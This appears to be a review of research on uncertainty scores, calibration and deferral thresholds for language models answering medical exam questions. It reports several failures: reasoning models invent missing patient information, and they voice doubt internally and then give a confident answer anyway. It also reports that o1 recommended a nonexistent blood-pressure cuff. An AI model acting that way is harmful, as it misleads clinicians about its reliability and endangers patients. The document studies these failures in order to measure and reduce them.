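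Their chart plots accuracy on the answered questions against the share deferred. With no questions deferred, Flan-PaLM's accuracy was probably close to 67.6%, its score in the main test with 11 runs per question. If agreement were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay at that level however many questions the researchers deferred. If every wrong answer had less agreement than every right one, accuracy would reach 100% once they had deferred the 32.4% of questions the model got wrong. At a deferral rate of 45%, accuracy had actually risen by about 15 points, which is roughly midway between these two cases.

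At these percentages, the model would get about 861 of the 1,273 test questions right and 412 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the model | 578 | 122 | 700 |
| Deferred to staff | 283 | 290 | 573 |

Deferral removes 70% of errors, but it sends staff nearly half of all questions, and the model had already answered about half of those correctly. More than one in six of the answers staff never see are still wrong. Singhal and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

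A more recent curve for a much smaller model is less favourable. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The score, which was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options, had an AUROC of 0.734. The model got 43.9% of all questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth with the highest scores. To reach that lower error rate, a clinic would have to send the other four-fifths to its staff, including about 1,070 questions that the model had answered correctly.

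### Token probability against stated confidence

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared two scores that need only one run. In 2024, they gave nine models 2,522 US licensing questions from MedQA, asked each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and retrieved the probability of the letter's token. Their AUROCs compare individual questions within one model, unlike MedAbstain's average set sizes.

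Token probability did better in all nine models. The table shows the results of applying the researchers' cut-off to token probability for five of them.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Deferred | Right among answered | Right among deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 28% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 79% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 46% | 96% | 59% |
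| GPT-4 | 79% | 0.61 | 0.82 | 40% | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 46% | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 57% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 70% | 82% | 45% |

(The shares deferred, and the accuracies of GPT-4 and Llama, are calculated from the published rates.)

For GPT-4o, the cut-off on token probability deferred 28% of the questions to staff and caught 87% of the errors. The best cut-off on its stated confidence deferred more questions (38%) and caught fewer errors (74%). GPT-3.5's stated confidence was almost useless, because 91% of its wrong answers were above the cut-off and so would not have been deferred.

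Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same questions on which they measured its performance, so the results would probably be a little worse on new questions. The cut-offs are also surprisingly high, rounding to 100% for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An answer to which GPT-4o gave a probability of 99% would have been deferred, and only 66% of the answers in its deferred group were right. A hospital that used a cut-off of 90% would have accepted many of these wrong answers.

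Both scores tended to work better in the more accurate models. The small models found exam questions from mainland China harder, and on these questions the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini. A score that works in English may therefore do little better than chance in a language the model knows less well.

Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70B). This makes sense because most of the reply was a fixed template, and the template's probability is little help in judging whether the medical answer is right.

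### The confidence that newer models state

When token probabilities are unavailable, a model's stated confidence may be the only uncertainty score a hospital can get from a single run. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model in a separate prompt to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

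| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, while Claude ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration. But Claude's lead over GPT-5 in calibration is too small to be meaningful. The researchers averaged ECE over specialties with only 100 questions each, and at that size even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 by chance.

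Boie and colleagues report no AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether these confidence scores would separate wrong answers from right ones. There is reason to doubt that Gemini's would. If Gemini was overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. That puts its average confidence at 99.8%, which leaves very little variation for ranking its answers. GPT-5 and Claude may have used a wider range of scores, but we can't confirm that from ECE alone.

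### Asking the same question several times

Sampling takes more computation than either of these scores, but in most comparisons it separates right answers from wrong ones better. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine models on 2,364 four-option MedQA questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, shuffling the options each time, and computed the entropy of the chosen answers. For four of the models, they also recorded the probability of the answer letter, so the two scores can be compared directly.

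| Model | AUROC, letter probability | AUROC, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Sampling did clearly better in three models and made no real difference in the fourth. Shuffling the answer options may explain part of the advantage. A model that picks whichever option is listed first can give that letter a high probability, but its choice will change when the order does.

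*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) is a larger comparison of methods, covering 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and ten open models released between 2023 and 2025. The models wrote out an answer along with the chosen letter. Semantic entropy over ten samples again did best overall. Scores based on token probabilities did poorly, which seems to contradict Bentegeac and colleagues. These scores work well for a single letter, but here the researchers computed them over all the words of a long answer, so the choice of option had little weight.

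Two of the ten models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, write out their reasoning before they answer. For these, the researchers tried a score that needs only one run. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a regression to predict whether the answer was right from these counts. They trained it on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

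| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.168 | 0.74 | 0.159 |
| Counts from the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.014 | 0.77 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.86 | 0.065 |

The counts did surprisingly well for such a crude method, and were better calibrated than semantic entropy, probably because the regression had learned from questions with known answers. A hospital could not reuse the same formula for another model, because more uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek but with right answers in s1.1. These results also cover only the six common specialties, and the method gave s1.1 little improvement on the less common ones.

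### Why discrimination and calibration come apart

The two studies by Testoni and Calixto include models that are good at one and poor at the other. All the scores in this table come from ten samples per question. The top two rows use one set of questions and the bottom two use another.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 0.83 | 0.173 |
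| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.90 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.2% | 0.71 | 0.040 |

The uncertainty scores of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than GPT-5.1's did, although Llama's confidence was about three times as far from its actual accuracy.

Unlike AUROC, ECE depends on the values of the scores, which partly reflect an arbitrary choice of formula. If eight of ten samples give option A and two give option B, the share that agree is 0.80. *Calibrated?* instead defines confidence as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, ln 4, which gives 0.64 for the same samples. Neither number is necessarily the probability of being right. Switching between the formulas would change ECE a good deal but leave most of the ranking intact.

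Mixtral, a 2023 model, had the opposite profile, with confidence close to its accuracy at each level but similar for many right and wrong answers. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, was 0.225, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the 0.24 a model with the same accuracy would have scored by stating 60% every time. DeepSeek scored 0.113, compared with 0.18 for always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy, even though its ECE was three times Mixtral's.

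GPT-4o's stated confidence in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues is a similar case. It was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.70 versus 0.87), which is what matters for choosing which answers to defer. The Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability, but a constant confidence of 89% would also have scored about 0.10, even though it can't distinguish between answers.

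If a clinic has to choose between good discrimination and good calibration, discrimination is usually the better choice because poor calibration is easier to repair. Mariya removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error in two small models by adjusting a single parameter, but rescaling cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one when both have the same score.

### Specialties and irrelevant details

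An overall AUROC or ECE can hide differences between kinds of question. Boie and colleagues found that the average ECE across their six models ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions, where accuracy was highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. We would expect this pattern if the models stated similarly high confidence in every specialty, since the gap between confidence and accuracy would then grow as accuracy fell.

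Differences in discrimination are harder to establish. In *Mind the Gap*, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, a gap that could easily be chance. Each specialty had 145 questions and the model answered about 90% of them correctly, so each figure rests on roughly 15 wrong answers. As models become more accurate, researchers need many more questions to measure how well a score identifies the remaining errors.

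In the same study, every model, from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, answered about 27% to 35% of speech and language pathology questions correctly, though GPT-4.1 scored close to 90% or higher on everything else. GPT-4.1's AUROC on these questions was 0.50, which is no better than chance. Such uniformly low accuracy may point to errors in the answer key, which would make any uncertainty score look useless.

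Scores can also shift with details irrelevant to the answer. In *Calibrated?*, the researchers added one sentence to each case, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual." That sentence lowered OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. A matching sentence with "heterosexual" lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. GPT-5.1 was much steadier: its accuracy fell by 1.4 points and its AUROC hardly changed. For the less stable models, the same cut-off could defer different shares of patients, and miss different shares of errors, depending on how a note described the patient.

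### When the model writes its own answer

Almost all of these results come from multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than the same questions without listed answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that models' average accuracy on 2,576 medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to answer in their own words. Accuracy dropped sharply even for GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model tested.

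Confidence doesn't necessarily drop too. Testoni and Calixto used GPT-5-mini to rewrite their MedQA questions as free-text questions, group the answers by meaning and grade them. They tested three models, again with ten samples each.

| Model | Accuracy with options | Accuracy in free text | Confidence with options | Confidence in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 37% | 60% | 71% |
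| Qwen3-30B | 73% | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 69% | 93% | 90% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 20 points, but its confidence fell by less than three. The other two models became more confident as they became less accurate. The confidence columns are not strictly comparable, because ten free-text answers can fall into as many as ten groups, while lettered answers fall into at most four. GPT-5-mini graded the free-text answers against a single exam answer, so it may have marked some acceptable answers wrong. Its marks matched an intensive care clinician's 89% of the time.

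Even so, the gap is large. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose from 0.07 on multiple-choice questions to 0.24 in free text, which is worse than the score of about 0.21 it would have got by stating 69% confidence for every answer. A cut-off chosen on multiple-choice questions would let through far more errors in free text. The confidence scores might still rank free-text answers usefully, but the researchers report no AUROC for them.

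In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well uncertainty scores separate right from wrong free-text answers. They gave GPT-4o 1,644 short-answer questions adapted from the UK's specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, and it got about half right. The questions came from a private collection, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers per question, had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity.

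That 0.76 is well below the 0.87 for GPT-4o's letter probabilities on MedQA, though the questions and the uncertainty scores both differ. Answer length seems to matter as well. For answers of more than 60 characters, the AUROC was 0.73 and accuracy was 36%. For answers under 15 characters, the AUROC was 0.88 and accuracy was 88%, but there were few of these and the AUROC could plausibly be as low as 0.74. When the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, was cut from 1.0 to 0.2, the AUROC fell to 0.71, presumably because the model gave the same answer more often even when it was wrong.

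The marking rule may have made semantic entropy look slightly better than it is. Penny-Dimri and colleagues counted a question as wrong if its two largest groups of answers were the same size, and such ties are more common when entropy is high. They tried other definitions of a right answer and found no significant change in discrimination.

Three specialists also checked 105 of the questions, and by their marks the AUROC was 0.97. This figure is hard to trust, and the result from the full set of questions is a safer guide. The specialists found that the software had grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of the questions they checked. Their marks also seem inconsistent. When all ten answers form one group, the answer with the lowest perplexity is the same whether the researchers pick it from the group or from all ten, so the two methods should have the same accuracy. But by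 the specialists' marks, accuracy on these questions was 90% with one method and 57% with the other.

Agreement between a model's sampled answers may be a weaker signal of correctness on harder clinical problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this agreement to measure confidence and found that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of 2024 and early 2025 were overconfident despite low accuracy.

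All of this evidence is medical, so it doesn't show how well the same scores would work on legal or financial questions. Even the medical evidence is limited, because *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

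## Which errors come without a warning of uncertainty?

Uncertainty scores miss the errors that a model makes confidently and consistently. These errors can be common enough to prevent a system from meeting a strict error limit, even when accuracy clearly falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and software sorts the answers into three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
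|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 56 | 8% |
| Medium | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Low | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The AUROC here is 0.75, about the same as semantic entropy achieved for GPT-4o on obstetrics and gynaecology questions. Deferring the medium- and low-confidence questions removes 120 of the 176 errors, but 56 of the other 700 answers are wrong, an error rate of 8%. A hospital with a limit of 2% could accept only 14 errors among 700 answers. All 700 have the same score, so the hospital can't use it to find the other 42 errors, and deferring some of the answers at random would leave the error rate at about 8%.

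### The error floor

Semantic entropy can produce a large top group like this one. If all ten sampled answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, and no cut-off can be stricter than that. Moving the cut-off therefore can't bring the error rate below the rate among answers with zero entropy.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests four small open models from 2024 and 2025 for this problem. It uses 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). It compares semantic entropy with a correctness probe trained on the model's activations just before it answers.

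Many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy at or near zero. The probe gave these same answers a wide range of scores, often with higher predicted risk for the wrong ones. It can do this because it is trained on questions with known answers.

The table gives the AUROC for each score, and for a combination of the two.

| Model | TriviaQA, entropy | TriviaQA, probe | TriviaQA, both | BioASQ, entropy | BioASQ, probe | BioASQ, both |
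|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Phillips and colleagues use Ministral, which got about half of the BioASQ questions wrong, to illustrate the floor on error rates. With semantic entropy or token probability alone, no cut-off brought its error rate below 15% unless the system answered very few questions, even though Ministral's semantic entropy has the highest AUROC of any score on BioASQ. Adding the probe lowered the floor. AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while meeting a strict error limit depends only on the most confident answers.

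### Does the system meet the error rate it was set?

The researchers define target calibration error (TCE) to measure the practical effect. They choose a target error rate α and find the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate on answered calibration questions at or below α. They then apply it to new questions and record the actual error rate, R(α). TCE is the average of |R(α) − α| over targets from 5% to 30%.

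If target error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% led to actual rates of 12%, 13% and 21%, the gaps would be 7, 3 and 1 percentage points, and TCE would be their average, about 0.037. Unlike ECE, TCE measures only whether a hospital that requests a 5% error rate would get one.

TCE counts an error rate below the target as a gap too. If no cut-off meets the target, the system answers nothing, and the researchers use the model's error rate on all questions as R(α). A high TCE can therefore mean that the system let through too many errors or that it answered nothing.

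These are the results for BioASQ:

| Model | Token probability | Token probability and probe | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.260 | 0.300 | 0.197 | 0.389 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.465 | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.187 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.061 |

Gemma's 0.465 is about what a system that never answered would get, since the model got 64% of the questions wrong and the average target is 17.5%. Qwen's 0.389 is also close to what never answering would give for that model, so with the combined score Qwen probably answered almost nothing at most targets.

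Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. The evidence clearly supports this for token probability, where adding the probe raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The evidence is much weaker for semantic entropy, where it raised AUROC in only five of the 12 and lowered TCE in only five, though it improved a measure of the whole risk-coverage curve in seven.

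The researchers name semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the main exception. The models were right on only 17% to 23% of those questions, and adding the probe raised Ministral's TCE from 0.196 to 0.532. They suggest that the probe is hard to calibrate when the model is so rarely right. All these figures are noisy because each comes from about 150 test questions. If the system answers 30 of them, one more error raises the error rate by more than three points.

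Low entropy doesn't explain why a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The model may hold a false belief, such as a wrong mechanism for a drug. The question may leave out a fact the answer depends on, and the model may make the same assumption about it each time. Or the model may know the relevant medicine but apply a familiar pattern to a case that doesn't fit the pattern. These causes can overlap, but they need different checks.

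### A shared false belief

Repeated samples all come from one model with one set of training data, unlike opinions from several doctors. If the model learned something false, every sample may repeat it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens in a system designed to reach agreement.

The system draws eight answers from one model, each with written reasons. If they disagree, it searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points, adds the documents it finds to the prompt, and draws eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds. From the second round on, the prompt also includes the earlier answers and a request for a response "towards lower entropy", so the model is partly following an instruction to agree.

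Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, gave the same answer all eight times in the first round on 746 MedQA questions (59%). That answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a much harder set of expert questions, the model gave eight matching answers in the first round on 29% of questions and was wrong on 79% of those.

Answers were less reliable when agreement took longer. On MedQA, the error rate was 58.2% when the system finished in round four. This difference does not show in the final vote, because the system stops only when the vote is unanimous or the rounds run out, so final agreement had an AUROC of 0.512, close to chance.

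Wang, Wang and Yang therefore built a score from the course of the deliberation, including how quickly the votes converged, whether a minority answer kept its support, whether later searches returned the same documents, and whether the written reasons supported one another. Its AUROC on MedQA was 0.696, much higher than that of the final vote but only slightly higher than the 0.677 of first-round agreement, which needs only ordinary repeated sampling.

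Questions with immediate agreement leave no deliberation to analyse, so the researchers used a second language model to check whether the conclusions of the eight written explanations implied one another. This check distinguished correct unanimous answers from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.587).

They also challenged each unanimous answer by having the model write search queries for evidence against it, retrieving up to eight documents, and drawing eight new answers with those documents in the prompt. The majority answer changed for 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Documents retrieved for other questions changed only 1.0% of the wrong answers, and the instruction to reconsider alone changed none, so the content of the evidence seems to have caused most of the changes.

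The challenge still missed most errors. If a hospital deferred every question on which the majority changed, it would defer about 41 of the 746 and catch 14 of the 100 errors. The error rate would fall only from 13.4% across all questions to about 12.2% among the rest. A finer score combines the share of the eight new answers that kept the original choice with the agreement between explanations. Its AUROC was 0.685.

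The researchers used this finer score in a certified abstention rule, which sets a cut-off using calibration questions so that the true error rate stays below a target with 95% confidence. They set separate cut-offs for questions where the eight answers agreed immediately and questions where they agreed later. If the answers never agreed, the system abstained. With a target of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the immediately unanimous MedQA questions, or about a third of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

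Scaled to all 746 unanimous questions, the result is roughly as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the system | 376 | 37 | 413 |
| Deferred to staff | 270 | 63 | 333 |

The rule catches about 63 of 100 errors that a measure of agreement would have missed. To do so, it sends staff 333 questions, about 81% of which the system had already answered correctly.

The 15% target is also loose, because answering all 746 questions would have produced an error rate of only 13.4%. The rule withheld answers partly because there were a limited number of calibration questions. With more of them, it answered 89.2% of unanimous questions at the same target. At a 10% target, it answered 21.9%, with an actual error rate of 6.5%. The researchers also tried a 5% target but report no certified answers for the unanimous MedQA questions.

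The challenge also took time, a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answer. All three models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may differ for larger models and free-text answers.

### A missing fact

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise questions that they can't properly answer. It introduces the test with a dog's owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model has to detect that the weight is missing, and more veterinary knowledge would not help it answer.

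AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups:

- the answer is unknown
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information lacks a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

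The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses enough doubt, asks for clarification or points out the problem with the question. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It missed 17% of the abstentions that people identified, so the published recall may be somewhat too low.

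Recall was lowest, close to zero, on MediQ, a set of medical questions. To make the questions unanswerable, the researchers removed all information about the patient and left only the final question and its answer options. This removes far more than the single fact missing in MedAbstain, yet the models almost always chose an answer. As with MedQA, the multiple-choice format may be partly responsible.

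Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, according to a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The table also includes o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
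| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, while accuracy rose slightly. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its recall stayed the same or fell. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and they also expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct, definite answers teach models to do this.

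The decline is not inevitable, since o1 abstained about as often as the ordinary Llama model. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary abstentions.

AbstentionBench measures what models write and doesn't compute uncertainty scores. When a question omits a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight, a model that never abstains might invent a different weight each time and so give different answers. Semantic entropy would then flag the question. If the model assumed the same typical weight every time, its answers would agree and its semantic entropy would be low. The benchmark can't show how often either case occurs.

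Later work points to the same problem in newer models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families. They told the models that information might be missing, but the reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the ordinary versions were generally better at abstaining.

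The researchers marked the sentences in each model's reasoning that discussed missing information. These reasoning models often identified the problem, within about the first quarter of the text, but then continued reasoning and often gave an answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

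Software could in principle read the reasoning and defer such questions. But when Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment, they found more of the missed abstentions and also more false alarms. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained four small models with a reward that discourages further reasoning once the model has determined whether something is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of question.

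More reasoning effort also reduced abstention in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family when *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions they should have declined. Model size made little difference there, as in AbstentionBench.

In the most recent study, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. Although the question is complete, this also tests whether a model notices that something necessary is missing.

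| Model | Answered, right option present | Accuracy of those answers | Answered, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | 92% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 70% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 68% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 59% | 90% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 99.8% | 58% | 98% |

(The accuracies are estimates calculated from the published medians.)

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across all eight models. The increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

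ChatGPT Astra's abstentions looked like a good basis for deferral only when the right option was present. It then declined most questions and was right on about 92% of those it answered. When the right option was missing, it still answered 26% of the questions, all of them wrongly. Assuming it again declined the questions it had declined before, it chose a wrong option on at least two-thirds of the questions it had previously got right. Some of its earlier right answers may therefore have come from picking the most plausible option. Flawed questions could also explain part of the result, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no expert reviewed them.

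### A familiar pattern misapplied

A question can contain all the information needed to answer it and still mislead a model because it resembles a more common case. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested this with 100 multiple-choice questions written for the study by its authors, several of them physicians. In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which would normally raise suspicion of a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible.

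In another case, a blood pressure reading needs to be repeated, but the patient is missing the limb normally used. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff, but no such cuff exists. It followed the familiar rule of repeating a doubtful reading even though the facts ruled that out.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52% of the questions correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers measured agreement by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. The leading models were overconfident, and their Brier scores were worse on these questions than on ordinary clinical knowledge questions.

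Agreement could still have helped to choose which questions to defer, but the study reports no AUROC that would test this. The study also used old models and deliberately strange questions, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform in ordinary practice.

In a more realistic case from MedQA, a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough with pus and signs of pneumonia. All eight answers from Qwen3-8B named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. None of the explanations took into account how long the patient had been in hospital.

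When Wang, Wang and Yang had the model search for evidence against this answer, its queries mentioned hospital-acquired pneumonia. With the retrieved documents in the prompt, all eight new answers were the correct one, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers think the search worked by drawing attention to a detail the model had ignored. The documents may also have supplied information the model lacked, so the case doesn't fully settle whether the error came from a misapplied pattern or a false belief.

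Such errors may be more common in some specialties. In emergency medicine, 11 of the 42 unanimous answers were wrong (26%), about twice the rate for MedQA as a whole. The researchers suggest that acute cases with several symptoms are especially likely to produce the same hasty assumption in all eight answers. Under the certified rule, which targets a 15% error rate, the rate in emergency medicine was 19.1%. The numbers are small, but a hospital could meet its overall limit and still exceed it in the emergency department, where there is the least time to correct a wrong answer.

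## What calibration does a deferral threshold need?

How well calibrated a confidence score must be depends on what the cut-off is for. A hospital that wants to defer a fixed share of questions needs only scores that rank the answers well. If it wants to keep errors below a limit, it needs to know how often the answers it doesn't defer are right, but the scores themselves need not be calibrated. The scores are treated as probabilities only when the cut-off is based on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a deferral, and even then they only have to put each answer on the correct side of the cut-off.

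### A cut-off from costs

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. The system compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from refusing and chooses whichever is lower. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with this approach.

When a refused question goes to a person, four quantities matter:

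- p, the probability that the model's answer is right
- L, the cost of an error
- k, the cost of asking the person
- e, the probability that the person gets this question wrong

Answering costs (1 − p)L on average. Deferring costs k + eL, because the hospital pays for the person's time and the person may also be wrong. Deferring is therefore cheaper when k + eL < (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p < 1 − e − k/L.

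To justify deferral, the person's accuracy, 1 − e, must exceed the model's by more than k/L. If an error costs 100 and asking costs 5, the cut-off is 0.85 for a person who is wrong 10% of the time and 0.65 for one who is wrong 30% of the time. The table shows how the cut-off changes with the cost of an error when asking still costs 5.

| Person's error rate | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
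| 10% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.695 |

As errors become more harmful, the cut-off rises toward the person's accuracy but never passes it. However dangerous a mistake would be, it isn't worth deferring a question that the model is more likely than the person to get right, at least if mistakes by either one do equal harm.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the simpler result for a person who is never wrong, where the cut-off is 1 − k/L, or 0.95 with these costs. Using that cut-off for a person who errs 10% of the time would send too many questions to staff. For example, it would defer a question the model has a 92% chance of getting right, even though the expected cost is 8 for answering and 15 for deferring.

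Chow's rule can also give right answers a cost or a reward. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) bases the rule on two differences: how much more a rejection costs than a right answer, and how much more an error costs than a right answer. Dividing the first difference by the second and subtracting the result from one gives the cut-off. With Kalai and colleagues' rewards and penalties, the cut-off becomes their threshold of L/(1 + L).

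### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time, so the cut-off is 0.85. If the software reports 0.90 confidence for answers that are right only 75% of the time, it keeps them at an expected cost of 25 each, whereas deferring them would cost 15 each.

Underconfidence can be just as costly. If the software reports 0.80 for answers that are right 95% of the time, it defers them at a cost of 15 each, when answering would have cost an average of 5. But a wrong confidence does no harm if it is on the same side of the cut-off as the answer's real chance of being right. For example, the hospital should not defer an answer reported at 0.99 even if its real chance of being right is 0.87.

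*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* is therefore stricter than necessary when it states that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which it considers impossible in practice.

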